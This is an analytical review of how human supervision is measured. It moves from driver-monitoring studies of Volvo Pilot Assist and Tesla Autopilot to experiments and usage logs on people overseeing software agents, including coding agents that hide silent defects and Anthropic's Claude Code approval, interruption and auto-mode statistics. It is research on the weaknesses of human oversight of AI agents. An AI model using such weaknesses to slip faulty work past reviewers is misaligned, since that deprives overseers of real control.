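The videos show that drivers became less engaged around first-stage reminders, so the rarer serious warnings and equally fast responses in the second and third rows do not necessarily mean that they were supervising better. Between the first and fourth weeks, the share of time with no hands on the wheel around these reminders rose by 33 percentage points. The shares of time spent on activities unrelated to driving and looking away from both the road and the central screen each rose by 9 points. Drivers also took their hands off again about a second sooner after an alert ended. Mueller and colleagues conclude that people had learned how long they could do other things before the car would escalate its warnings.

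In week 1, most reminders were false alarms, sent to drivers who were touching the wheel too lightly for the sensor to detect. By week 4, more than half went to drivers who had let go. The sensor could also miss that a driver had let go, because a knee could move the wheel as well as a hand. Drivers used a knee or another part of the body to answer at least 126 of the reminders.

The steady response time offers limited reassurance because it covers only drivers who had both hands off the wheel when the alert began. They were a minority in week 1 and a majority in week 4, so the two averages come from different sets of moments.

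A touch on the wheel can therefore be evidence of attention in week 1 and a learned answer to a reminder in week 4. Suppose a carmaker decides, after a short study, that a driver who touches the wheel within three seconds of a reminder is paying attention. In this invented example, attentive drivers always respond in time. Inattentive drivers do so a quarter of the time in week 1 and, with practice, nine times out of ten in week 4. They have also become more common:

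| Per 100 reminders | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive drivers | 80 | 60 |
| Inattentive drivers | 20 | 40 |
| Inattentive drivers who respond in time | 5 | 36 |
| All responses in time | 85 | 96 |
| Share of those responses that come from attentive drivers | 94% | 63% |

Between week 1 and week 4, the pass rate rises from 85 to 96 per cent even though the number of inattentive drivers doubles from 20 to 40. The time limit identifies 15 of them in week 1 but only 4 in week 4. The carmaker could shorten the limit to two seconds, but this works only while inattentive drivers respond more slowly than attentive ones. Once drivers nudge the wheel out of habit, no time limit will separate the two groups.

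Measuring gaze might not have solved the problem. Around first-stage reminders, the share of time drivers spent looking at neither the road nor the screen rose by 9 percentage points, but the share spent looking at the screen fell by 8, so the share spent looking at the road probably changed little. The reminders also drew attention away from the road, although they were meant to keep it there. Drivers looked at the road for 77 per cent of the ten seconds before a first-stage reminder but only 56 per cent of the time while it was showing, because many looked at the screen where it appeared.

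Mueller and colleagues still think that escalating reminders are useful. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth, and they argue that losing the system for the rest of a trip deters misuse. I find this plausible, but one person accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, and there was no comparison group with different reminders.

The study has other limits. The researchers coded behaviour only during alerts and up to ten seconds before and after them, so they do not know how attentive drivers were on the rest of their trips. They could not code gaze for about a third of the first-stage alerts, partly because of darkness and sunglasses. Some drivers triggered far more alerts than others. The drivers were also all getting used to an unfamiliar car, and nobody knows whether their habits had settled by the fourth week.

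### Tesla drivers who still took over

None of this proves that the drivers would have failed when they were needed. In *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT found that Tesla drivers still responded to difficult situations after long use of Autopilot. They called this functional vigilance. Unlike the IIHS, they used "disengagement" to mean that Autopilot stopped driving and the person took over, so a disengagement in their study can be a sign of good supervision.

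Both findings could be true. Reagan and colleagues note that people tend to take up other activities when they see no threat ahead. A driver might eat a sandwich on an empty stretch of motorway and put it down well before roadworks. That driver would look distracted in the Volvo study and vigilant in a study of difficult situations. A silent failure on the empty stretch, however, would give the driver no reason to put the sandwich down beforehand.

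The drivers also differ between the two kinds of study. Long-term Autopilot users are those who neither gave up on it nor had a crash that ended their use. They may be better supervisors than average, or they may just have been lucky. The IIHS and AgeLab volunteers were mostly new to this technology and had not chosen to buy it. Their behavior in the first month may be experimenting that experienced owners have stopped doing, or it may be the start of habits that get worse.

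A more serious problem arises if researchers look for difficult situations only among the occasions when drivers took over. They will find a response every time, because this sample excludes drivers who did nothing. For example, drivers might take over in 950 of 1,000 situations that require it. Of the 50 misses, 49 might end harmlessly because the car copes or someone else gets out of the way, and one might end in a crash. The takeover record would then show 950 responses in 950 situations, and the accident record would show one crash. Researchers could calculate the real response rate of 95 per cent only if they also found the 49 harmless misses.

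Researchers using videos to judge drivers' vigilance would have to decide which situations called for a takeover and how early it had to come. Counting every takeover before a collision as a success would give a higher success rate than counting only those made before the car leaves its lane. Two teams could therefore watch the same videos and reasonably disagree about how vigilant the drivers were.

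The absence of crashes in a study adds very little evidence. If an event does not occur in *n* independent trials, a common statistical rule gives about 3/*n* as the highest rate compatible with the data at 95 per cent confidence. Even if nobody crashes in 12,161 miles, the distance the Tesla volunteers drove on Autopilot, the true rate could be as high as about one crash every 4,000 miles, or three a year for someone who drives 12,000 miles. The 29 Volvo drivers covered even less distance, using Pilot Assist for about 32 hours in total.

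Ian Reagan of the IIHS said in 2020 that investigators had named driver disengagement as a major factor in every investigation of a fatal crash with partial automation that the institute had seen. But crash investigations cover only occasions when supervision failed, and records of takeovers cover only occasions when it worked, so neither gives the rate at which drivers respond.

An experiment by McDonnell and colleagues also gives reason to doubt that drivers simply stop paying attention. According to Reagan and colleagues, the researchers tested drivers on fixed routes before and after they had used a partially automated car in daily life for six weeks. Afterward, the drivers' workload was higher with the automation on than in manual driving, although on a simple stretch of interstate it had fallen since the first test. But people on a test drive know they are being measured, so these drivers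 may have remained able to supervise closely without doing so on their way to work.

Hands-free systems, such as Ford's BlueCruise, use a camera to check where the driver is looking instead of requiring a touch on the wheel. Drivers might learn to pass this check too, by glancing up just often enough. We can't tell from the studies of Pilot Assist and Autopilot whether they do, because both systems required hands on the wheel.

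### Interviews about tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence of whether drivers feel in control, which cameras do not record. They used 103 interviews with users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta, a test version of a system that also makes turns and drives on city streets. They left out four interviews in German and analysed the other 99. The interviews averaged 78 minutes and covered people's experience of safety, trust and everyday use.

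The researchers coded the answers against the two conditions of meaningful human control. One condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to people's reasons, which the researchers took to be drivers' and the manufacturer's expectations of safety. They then searched the transcripts for passages about emergency braking, collision warnings, blind-spot monitoring and lane-keeping. For each passage, they checked whether the feature had behaved as Tesla describes it and whether the driver felt safe and trusted it.

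More than 80 per cent of the passages about lane-keeping and blind-spot monitoring were positive on both counts. Those about emergency braking and collision warnings were more mixed. One driver was grateful that the car had braked for a vehicle they had not seen, while another had to steer around a piece of wood that the car would have driven over. Sometimes a feature worked as specified but still made people uneasy, for example when the car kept to its lane but passed very close to parked cars.

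No interview passage described a driver who still felt good about a feature after it had failed. This doesn't show that drivers' trust follows the system's real performance, because drivers can only report failures they noticed. If a blind-spot monitor missed a car that the driver also missed, and nothing happened, the driver would go on trusting it and have nothing to tell the interviewer. Similarly, someone may feel safe with emergency braking that has never had to activate.

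To assess tracing, the researchers needed a person who understands the system and accepts responsibility for what it does. They chose the driver because Tesla's instructions assign responsibility to drivers. This makes the condition easier to assess, but it accepts Tesla's view of who is responsible, while the theory leaves that question open and designers can also count as controllers. The researchers also took their criteria from Tesla's instructions, which require drivers to stay alert, keep both hands on the wheel, be ready to take corrective action and remain responsible.

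Users knew these rules but didn't always follow them. Thirty-nine said they drove with both hands on the wheel, and 13 described using only one. Some had adapted to the reminders in ways that closely resemble what the Tesla volunteers learned in a month. One rested their hands under the wheel and jiggled it whenever a prompt appeared. Another let the weight of one hand pull on the wheel so that prompts rarely appeared. A third could no longer rest a hand on top of the wheel, as they did when driving manually, because Autopilot didn't detect it.

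Many drivers also behaved differently with the two systems. They tended to relax with Autopilot on the highway, and one admitted to no longer paying full attention on familiar roads. With Full Self-Driving Beta, which they trusted less, they kept their hands ready and watched closely. Supervising a simulated car that fails every couple of minutes is probably much more like using Full Self-Driving Beta than using Autopilot on the highway. Results from such a simulator might describe fairly well how people supervise a system they distrust, but be of little use for predicting how they supervise one they trust.

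Some users said the automation made them more attentive because it freed them to look further ahead and check all their mirrors. This is possible, and an indicator based on hands would miss it completely. But enthusiasts would also like to believe it, and the interviews cannot establish whether it is true.

### Responsible but relaxed

The interview findings on responsibility seem to match those from the simulator. Drivers in the Delft experiment by George and colleagues rated their felt responsibility fairly high in both steering modes, and Tesla users who discussed the matter accepted that they were responsible. One said that a crash would be their own fault, not Tesla's, and another expected to lose in court if they blamed Autopilot.

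Only 19 participants appear in this category. The question about control and responsibility is missing from the published list of questions, and the researchers reconstructed it from answers in which people read it aloud. They also dropped any theme that fewer than five drivers mentioned, so up to four people could have rejected responsibility without appearing in the results. The finding is therefore evidence that some users accept responsibility, but it does not establish that 19 per cent do or that nobody refuses it.

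The users and the simulator drivers may also have been describing different things. Someone who expects to lose in court is describing who would be blamed, which can stay the same even when they look away from the road. The simulator drivers gave their ratings right after a drive with a near-collision, and may have been reporting how they felt at that moment. Some of the Delft participants did say that they felt less responsible on monotonous roads.

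Suryana's (2026) doctoral dissertation at Delft, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, includes the proposition that the only way to keep people feeling responsible during automated driving is to have them continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. Dutch doctoral propositions are claims to defend in debate, so this is not a finding. If it is right about the momentary feeling of responsibility, responsibility ratings from a simulator full of dangerous events would fall once people got used to a reliable car. The interviews suggest that the belief about blame could persist anyway.

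Neither kind of responsibility guarantees that drivers will supervise the car. Suryana and colleagues found that users generally acknowledged their responsibility, yet several got around the checks by applying weight to the steering wheel so that the car would register a hand. They conclude that moral responsibility alone is not enough to make people follow the rules. Drivers could therefore rate their felt responsibility as highly in the sixth month of ownership as in the simulator, and the ratings could still fail to distinguish careful drivers from careless ones.

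The choice of participants probably made the answers more favourable. The researchers recruited people through Tesla groups on social media and through other participants. Tesla had chosen Full Self-Driving Beta users partly by their safety scores, and had told them that every driver is responsible for staying alert. These participants are likely to know the official rules and may want to defend the technology. They also spoke to an interviewer on video, which makes it awkward to admit to reckless driving. I would therefore give more weight to their admissions of inattention than to their assurances that they always watch the road.

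The interviews were not designed to study meaningful human control. Some questions, such as whether people kept their hands on the wheel, happened to match the tracing criteria, but none was written to assess tracking, so the researchers had to search by keyword. They also had to infer drivers' knowledge from their behaviour. A driver who keeps only one hand on the wheel may not know the rule or may be ignoring it, and only a driver who doesn't know it would fail the requirement that somebody understands the system. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that the data were retrospective and recommend new interviews designed around the theory, along with objective driving records.

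### The same video, different explanations

Combining interviews with recordings would help because video shows what drivers do but often not why. In the Tesla study, the researchers couldn't tell whether a driver looking at the central screen was checking the speed or choosing music, so they counted every such glance as related to driving. A driver who takes both hands off the wheel may have forgotten about the road, or may have looked well ahead and decided that nothing could go wrong for the next few seconds. Anyone trying to improve the reminders would need to know which.

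Suryana's dissertation similarly distinguishes between the two conditions of meaningful human control, stating that records of driving behaviour can capture aspects of tracking during particular events, but that tracing cannot be inferred from behaviour alone. That seems right, because understanding a system and accepting responsibility for it are partly states of mind. Researchers can ask people about both, but the answers have the same weaknesses as the Tesla interviews.

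Even a complete account of drivers' reasons would leave open how they would have responded to a failure. Suppose a volunteer reads a message for six seconds while Autopilot keeps the car in its lane. If the steering had failed two seconds in, the driver might have felt the car drift and corrected it, or might have looked up too late. Studies have linked longer glances away from the road to more crashes, but the drivers in those studies were steering the car themselves. Reagan and colleagues point out that, other things being equal, a distracted driver should be safer with the automation than without it. Whether that help outweighs the extra distraction is unknown, and it can't be determined from four weeks of video in which the steering never failed.

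## Experiments on people who supervise software agents

A person who supervises a software agent reads a plan, a log of steps or a changed file, and answers when the agent asks for permission. By contrast, written answers from drivers in the Delft simulator at the end of the experiment show that they got much of their sense of control through their hands.

### What drivers felt through the wheel

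George and colleagues sorted these answers by theme. Drivers felt more in control when they could reach the wheel at any time and override the car easily. They felt less in control when the wheel pushed against what they wanted to do, or when they had to readjust after an abrupt takeover. The car's path and timing also mattered, and one driver felt misunderstood when the car returned to its lane too early. Only a few of the 24 drivers mentioned each theme, so the answers show which cues can matter but not how common they are.

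These cues carry over to software to very different degrees:

- Steering resistance has no real counterpart. An agent may restore a line that the user has just deleted, but the user feels nothing and may not notice.
- Light forces on the wheel told some drivers what the car was about to do, even if they were looking in a mirror at the time. A written plan informs only someone who reads it.
- Abrupt handovers have a weak counterpart. If an agent stops halfway and asks for help, the user has to work out what it has already done. But the files don't drift into oncoming traffic in the meantime.
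- Path and timing carry over best, because a plan can list the steps in order before the agent takes any of them. Drivers had to infer the car's path from its movement.

### Counterparts for the driving measures

Each of the main driving measures has a nearest equivalent in software, but none of them survives the move intact:

| Driving measure | Nearest software counterpart | What breaks |
|---|---|---|
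| Takeover time | Time from the agent's faulty step to the user's intervention | The user may be away from the screen, or the fault may show only long after the agent has finished |
| Minimum time to collision | Steps left before an irreversible action | Steps have no fixed length, and often nobody knows in advance which action is irreversible |
| Steering conflict | Edits to the agent's work and rejected requests | People also edit out of taste or because they changed their mind, and they can't object to what they haven't read |
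| Gaze on the road | Time spent on a plan or code change | An open window doesn't prove that anyone is reading, and experts may need less time than beginners |
| Hands on the wheel | Clicking to approve | A hand on the wheel keeps the driver ready to correct the car, while a click lets the agent go ahead |

Even in cars, it is unclear how steering conflict relates to felt control. Drivers wrote that opposing forces took control away from them. Yet in an exploratory analysis of the shared-control drives, George and colleagues found that drivers felt more in control when there was more conflict (slope 0.39, p = 0.01). They did not correct for the number of tests, so the result may be due to chance. Even if it is, steering conflict has no established meaning that could be used to interpret a count of edits and rejections.

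Takeover time is a valid measure of control only if the situation gets worse while the person hesitates. A software agent that has asked for permission may wait, even overnight, so a slow answer could come from careful reading, a lunch break or a forgotten window. Looking away is also less informative than in a car, because a user who does something else while the agent works may still check the result thoroughly later.

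Harm can also take days to appear. If an agent introduces an error on Monday and a customer finds it on Thursday, the intervention time is three days, mostly because the error stayed hidden. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists better measures for such cases, including the delay before detection and the effects that remain after somebody restores the system. It also describes how an agent can keep a wrong intermediate result and reuse it in later steps. The number of steps left before an irreversible action is therefore a poor measure of how much work has already gone wrong.

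Finally, a driver supervises one car, but one person may supervise many agents. If each agent needs a careful five-minute review every 20 minutes, one person can keep up with four agents. With eight, the average review can take only two and a half minutes. Anyone who treated review time as a sign of attention would conclude that the person had become half as attentive, although only the workload had changed.

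### A firefighting game without physical cues

Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, measured control in a task without physical cues. Their 72 participants supervised simulated firefighting agents on a two-dimensional map of a building, using buttons and a message window. Each person did two tasks of up to 15 minutes, with a different agent in each.

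The agents chose who should make each morally sensitive decision, such as whether to send firefighters in to rescue a critically injured victim. They used formulas, based on advice from Rotterdam firefighters and a survey of 54 people, to predict how sensitive each decision was on a scale from 0 to 6. For a rescue in a dangerously hot building, with the victim far from the source of the fire, the score is 6.47 minus 0.05 for every minute before the building is due to collapse, or 4.47 with 40 minutes left. The less autonomous agent handed over every decision above 3.5, and the more autonomous agent only those above 5, so the participant would make this decision with the first agent but not with the second. Participants could overrule any allocation.

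According to the survey, people start to feel uncomfortable about an agent making a decision when the decision scores about 4.2. The researchers therefore thought that participants should take back any decision scoring from 4.2 to 5 that the more autonomous agent kept for itself. On average, participants took back 27 per cent of these decisions. Only 53 per cent of participants noticed that the agents differed in autonomy, although one handed over 71 per cent of decisions and the other 19 per cent.

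The researchers combined five measures into an overall score for meaningful human control: a rating of felt control, a quiz about the situation, a quiz about the agent, the share of correct responses to the agent's allocations, and a rating of moral responsibility. They converted each to a scale from 0 to 1 and used the lowest as the score. The average score was 50.6 per cent with the less autonomous agent and 46.9 per cent with the more autonomous one, a small but statistically significant difference.

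Taking the lowest value is partly justified because someone who doesn't understand an agent can't control it properly, however responsible they feel. But it treats a quiz score of 50% as the same amount of control as a rating at the midpoint of a scale, and nothing in the theory supports that.

The scoring also favours the less autonomous agent. That agent handed over every decision that the researchers thought a person should make, so a participant who never overruled it would get full marks for their responses. With the more autonomous agent, the same participant would make an error every time the agent kept a decision from 4.2 to 5. The response score was the lowest of the five in 19 per cent of cases with the more autonomous agent but only 1 per cent with the other. Some of the difference in measured control may therefore reflect how little supervision the less autonomous agent needed.

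Some participants saw the possible consequences of each option when an agent allocated a decision. They took back more decisions than participants who saw other explanations, but their composite control score was not detectably higher. If taking back sensitive decisions is part of control, the count of interventions showed an improvement that the composite score did not.

### Hits and misses without a ground truth

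In *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024) proposed using signal detection theory to classify what supervisors do. If a robot wrongly keeps a sensitive decision for itself, intervening is a hit and not intervening is a miss. If it rightly keeps a non-sensitive decision, intervening is a false alarm.

The researchers discussed this with a focus group of five experts on meaningful human control. Two argued that the hit rate matters for control but the share of interventions that were necessary does not. All five thought that misses due to overload show a lack of control, which fits the rule that people's responsibility should not exceed their ability.

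Ignoring false alarms seems a mistake. Suppose a robot keeps 20 decisions, four of which a person should make. Someone who takes back all 20 has a perfect hit rate but has exercised no judgement. Someone who takes back three of the four and no others has a hit rate of 75 per cent, yet is clearly better at telling the cases apart. Taking back everything may be tolerable for 15 minutes in a game, but a person supervising eight agents would soon run out of time.

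The classification also depends on knowing which decisions were truly sensitive. In the 2025 experiment, the threshold of 4.2 came from the average comfort of survey respondents, and Verhagen and colleagues acknowledge that no absolute truth exists. A participant who left a decision at 4.3 to the agent may have failed to notice that it was sensitive, or may have been more comfortable with the agent than the average respondent. The 27 per cent figure is therefore hard to interpret as a detection rate.

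George and colleagues consider their driving simulator more ecologically valid than a firefighting game because driving involves continuous actions and the game only discrete ones. That is a good argument when the results are meant to apply to drivers, but the game is a closer match for someone who approves and rejects an agent's steps by clicking.

### Editing plans and reading logs

Software allows people to intervene before it acts. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), He, Demartini and Gadiraju gave participants a language-model agent for everyday tasks such as planning a trip or making a currency transaction. The agent first wrote a step-by-step plan, which the participant could edit. It then turned the plan into actions and presented them one at a time, so the participant could get involved again. The researchers judged the outcome mainly by the quality of the plan and the accuracy of the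 actions.

In this design, a user who corrects the plan thoroughly may have nothing left to reject during execution. If only interventions during execution were counted, this user would look passive and would score worse than someone who skipped reviewing the plan and then had to stop the agent three times. Takeover counts in cars don't have this problem because drivers who supervise lane-keeping have no comparable planning stage.

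The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a far weaker model than those in use in 2026, and acted only in a simulated environment. Stronger agents make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes they still make may look more convincing. The results on how well people corrected this agent's plans would therefore need to be replicated with current agents before being applied to them.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. Participants checked its work with the existing display, a long list of steps with summaries in between, and missed small errors that had large effects. A redesigned interface reduced the time participants spent finding errors in question-answering tasks.

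If a better display lets people find errors faster, less time spent on a log can mean better supervision, so review time is comparable only between people who use the same display. The studies also found that participants' ideas of a correct answer were subjective and changed as they worked. Driving researchers rarely have this problem, because both the driver and the experimenter can tell whether the car has hit a motorcycle.

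### Programmers and silent defects

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) is the closest software equivalent of the Delft experiment. It asked 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it failed the automated checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the other two, it contained a silent defect, which the checks did not catch. Participants had to pass the checks before finishing, but were warned in the instructions that these covered only basic functions.

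In one task, the agent had to calculate a customer's balance, and its code ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should then be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal it.

The researchers had usable results for 71 silent defects, of which participants fixed 28 (39 per cent). By tracing what people did, they could say where each attempt ended:

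| Where the attempt ended | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| The participant relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| They made only generic checks, such as asking the agent to "check" its code | 23 |
| They tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| They produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| They recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| They fixed it | 28 |

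Because the researchers knew where each defect was, they could also test which indicators separated successes from failures:

| Indicator | Defect fixed | Defect not fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the solution, first round (1–5) | 4.30 | 4.12 |
| Confidence in the solution, second round (1–5) | 4.22 | 3.94 |
| Self-rated thoroughness (1–5) | 4.14 | 3.49 |
| Time on the task | 10.8 min | 5.8 min |
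| Share of time without typing | 62% | 43% |
| Eye fixations per minute | 147 | 167 |

Participants' confidence was nearly useless as an indicator of success. They rated it 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 failures. Their ratings of their own thoroughness tracked success better, but only when the researchers compared the same person's ratings across tasks. Among the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and not the other, the thoroughness rating averaged 0.93 points higher for the task where they succeeded. People who generally gave themselves higher ratings did not check more than others. Hindsight may also explain some of the link, because participants gave the rating after the task, and someone who has just found a defect has good reason to think they checked thoroughly.

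Time on the task has a similar weakness, although it looks like the best indicator. Participants who found a defect then had to fix it and test the code again, so a longer time is partly a result of success. The time before a participant first suspected a problem would be a fairer measure of supervision. Pauses in typing are ambiguous too. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that people were reading or thinking, but some may have been waiting for the agent to make a correction.

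The gaze data are a reason for caution about borrowing measures from driving. Across all silent-defect tasks, successful attempts had fewer fixations per minute than failed ones. But the 16 people with one success and one failure made about seven more fixations per minute when they succeeded. A high fixation rate would therefore point to failure if an employer compared programmers with each other, but to success if a tool compared one programmer's gaze with that programmer's own habits. Heart and breathing measures from a watch did not separate successes from failures. Signs of arousal simply declined during the session, much as heart rate did in Heikoop's platoon experiment.

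A visible failure may have briefly made people more careful. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Overall, people fixed about the same share of silent defects before a visible failure (39 per cent) as after one (40 per cent).

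### Realistic screens, unrealistic work

These experiments have an advantage over driving simulators because they don't have to imitate motion or a sense of speed. Programmers on the job also sit in front of a screen with an editor and a chat window. The experiments differ from the job in the work that participants do.

Four of the six programming tasks started with faulty code. The agent's first version passed the checks in four tasks but was still wrong in two of them. After the first round, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done. One participant suspected a trap in the questions and checked more thoroughly. The share of silent defects that people fixed rose from 28 per cent in the first round to 51 per cent in the second. Someone whose agent has worked well for months has no such reason for suspicion, so even the first-round figure may be too high for everyday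 use.

The lack of consequences has the opposite effect. Another participant said that the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would check more if the outcome were serious. In the firefighting game, the simulated firefighters always turned back when conditions were too dangerous, so a bad decision could not kill them. Most participants rescued every victim. Verhagen and colleagues argue that high stakes and time pressure make their findings more ecologically valid, but only the time pressure was real.

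The tasks were also small and unfamiliar. A single function takes minutes to read, whereas a deployed agent may change dozens of files in a project that the reviewer has known for years. Errors would be harder to find in such a large change, though knowing the project would help. Neither experiment lasted long enough for habits to form, and no participant had to supervise several agents at once.

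It would therefore be wrong to quote 39 per cent as the share of defects that programmers catch. The result varied by task from 8 per cent for the hardest defect to 75 per cent for the easiest. The comparison of indicators is more useful, since there is no obvious reason why confidence would be a better guide outside the laboratory.

### Do the findings transfer even if the measures don't?

Someone optimistic about the driving research could accept that takeover time and steering conflict are useless for software agents, but argue that the underlying findings still apply: people relax after a run of successes, miss faults when faults are rare, and feel more in control than they are.

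The software experiments support the last of these best. Programmers were confident about code that was wrong, just as the Delft drivers' sense of control showed no sign of falling when they came closer to a collision. There is less evidence that people relax after success. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, and one said they checked a system's work at first but stopped once they knew it was doing well. The low success rate after one correct task fits this, but it comes from only six people.

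None of these experiments varied how often faults occurred, so the effect of rarity on supervisors of software agents can only be inferred from other work. Radiologists missed more cancers when cancers were rare, even though they could look at each mammogram for as long as they liked. Unlimited time to read a code change would therefore probably not stop supervisors from missing more faults when faults are rare.

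The opposing view holds that supervising code is a different task from supervising a car. A driver who sees an obstacle needs to realise that the car will not avoid it and then brake, whereas a programmer may have to think of a test that nobody has asked for before any problem is visible. Complacency is a poor explanation for 14 of the 43 failures, in which participants went beyond generic checks and looked into a specific risk, but chose the wrong one, misread the result or could not repair the code.

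Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but if the pattern is real, practice at supervising agents does not make up for weaker programming skills.

The other 29 failures, in which people made only generic checks or none of their own, could support either view. Someone who asks the agent to check its own code may not be thinking, or may not know what to test. A reminder to pay attention might help in the first case but would not in the second.

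On this evidence, the findings about driving are a reasonable guide to why people stop checking, but a poor guide to how good their checks are. Supervision of software needs its own measures of that quality. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes one candidate, the share of a system's work that people must review to reach a given reliability. Two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 points needed human review of 39.2 and 29.6 per cent of their work to reach the same target of 76 per cent. This share measures how much supervision a system requires, but not whether a particular person provides it.

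The most informative measure of supervisors in these experiments was whether they produced evidence that could have revealed the fault. The driving indicators include no equivalent, and supervisors can't fake it by keeping a window open or clicking at the right moment. However, scorers can use this measure only if they already know what the fault is.

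## Records of people supervising deployed software

Companies that offer software agents keep logs of which actions users approve, refuse or interrupt. These logs cover months of ordinary work by far more people than an experiment could recruit. However, researchers did not plant the faults, so the logs seldom show which of the agent's actions were wrong.

Many of the published figures come from Anthropic's measurements of its own coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic used some of the results to justify changing the product. Its AI model, Claude, did much of the classifying because privacy constraints kept staff from inspecting the data.

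### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked for permission before running a command or changing a file. Users could choose to approve everything automatically, and could interrupt the agent while it worked. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked both among people who had signed up after 19 September 2025. It counted interruptions per turn, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

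| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as people changing strategy, from checking each step to watching for trouble. This is plausible, because someone who approves every step can refuse the next one and so has little need to interrupt.

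The same figures could also come from weaker control. An experienced user may let the agent work for longer in each turn, which leaves more time for an interruption. If a new user interrupts 5 per cent of turns, an experienced user who is just as likely to interrupt in any given minute, but whose turns last twice as long, will interrupt 9.75 per cent (1 − 0.95²).

Interruptions also replace refusals, which the 9 per cent figure doesn't include. If each turn contained five requests and the user refused 3 per cent of requests, the overall rate Anthropic later reported, about 14 per cent of turns would contain at least one refusal. A user who stopped refusing and instead interrupted 9 per cent of turns would be stepping in during fewer turns than before.

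Many interruptions are for reasons other than catching a mistake. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32 per cent. In 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent users had enough help to continue alone.

The most experienced users are also unusual, since reaching 750 sessions in the five months between the sign-up date and publication required about five sessions a day. People who tried the agent and gave up are missing from this group, as they are from studies of long-term Autopilot users. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings push newcomers towards approving each step.

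Interventions per session by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic presents fewer interventions by staff as a good sign, and more interruptions by customers as evidence of active monitoring. Both readings may be right, but then the number of interventions alone can't measure human control.

More detailed records could separate the two explanations:

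| What to examine | If users are watching for trouble | If control has weakened |
|---|---|---|
| Which turns users interrupt | Mostly those in which the agent is going wrong | Faulty and sound turns about equally often |
| When they interrupt | Soon after the faulty step | Late, or only after the agent has finished |
| Faulty steps that nobody stops | No more than with step-by-step approval | More than with step-by-step approval |

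These comparisons should follow the same people over time on similar tasks. All of them depend on knowing which steps were faulty.

### Two users who both approve 93 per cent

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 per cent of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97 per cent. Neither gives the sample or period behind its figure, so the difference is not evidence that people became less careful. But Anthropic argues that a rate as high as 97 per cent suggests many users click without reviewing each command.

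The rejection rate can't establish how well users identify harmful requests. In an invented example, two users each receive 1,000 requests, 20 of them harmful, and each rejects 7%. The first rejects 70 at random, which would catch one or two harmful requests on average. The second rejects 18 harmful requests and 52 harmless ones.

| | First user | Second user |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests rejected | 1.4 on average | 18 |
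| Harmless requests rejected | 68.6 on average | 52 |
| Harmful requests approved | 18.6 on average | 2 |
| Approval rate | 93% | 93% |

The first user's sensitivity (d′ in signal detection theory) is 0, and the second's is about 2.9. A perfect reviewer, who rejected only the 20 harmful requests, would approve 98 per cent, which is more than Claude Code users do. An approval rate does limit how many harmful requests a user can have caught. A user who rejects 30 requests in 1,000 can't have stopped more than 30 harmful ones, so if 60 were harmful, at least half got through.

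The rate also depends on which requests reach the user. Users can write rules that approve certain commands automatically, and by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written one for shell commands. Most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts switched off.

Suppose the second user writes a rule that lets through 800 harmless requests she would have approved anyway. She now sees 200 requests and rejects the same 70, so her approval rate is 65 per cent even though her judgement hasn't changed.

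On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. In this mode, a classifier checks the riskier actions, and Claude Code returns to manual approval only after the classifier has blocked actions repeatedly. Approval rates from before and after that date therefore cover different sets of requests, which makes any trend across it hard to interpret.

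Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents, compared with 3 per cent of permission requests. This may be because they read plans more carefully, but people also reject plans when they prefer another approach or have changed their mind.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, provides some evidence that users concentrate on the plan. According to a classifier that listed the decisions in each session, users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. A user who has settled the plan may have good reason to approve most of the steps that follow.

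People with more expertise in the task let the agent do more between instructions. The agent took about 12 actions per prompt in expert sessions and 5 in novice sessions. Sessions by people of intermediate skill or above also reached "verified success" more often, 28 to 33 per cent of the time compared with 15 per cent for novices. People who check in less often therefore do not necessarily have less control.

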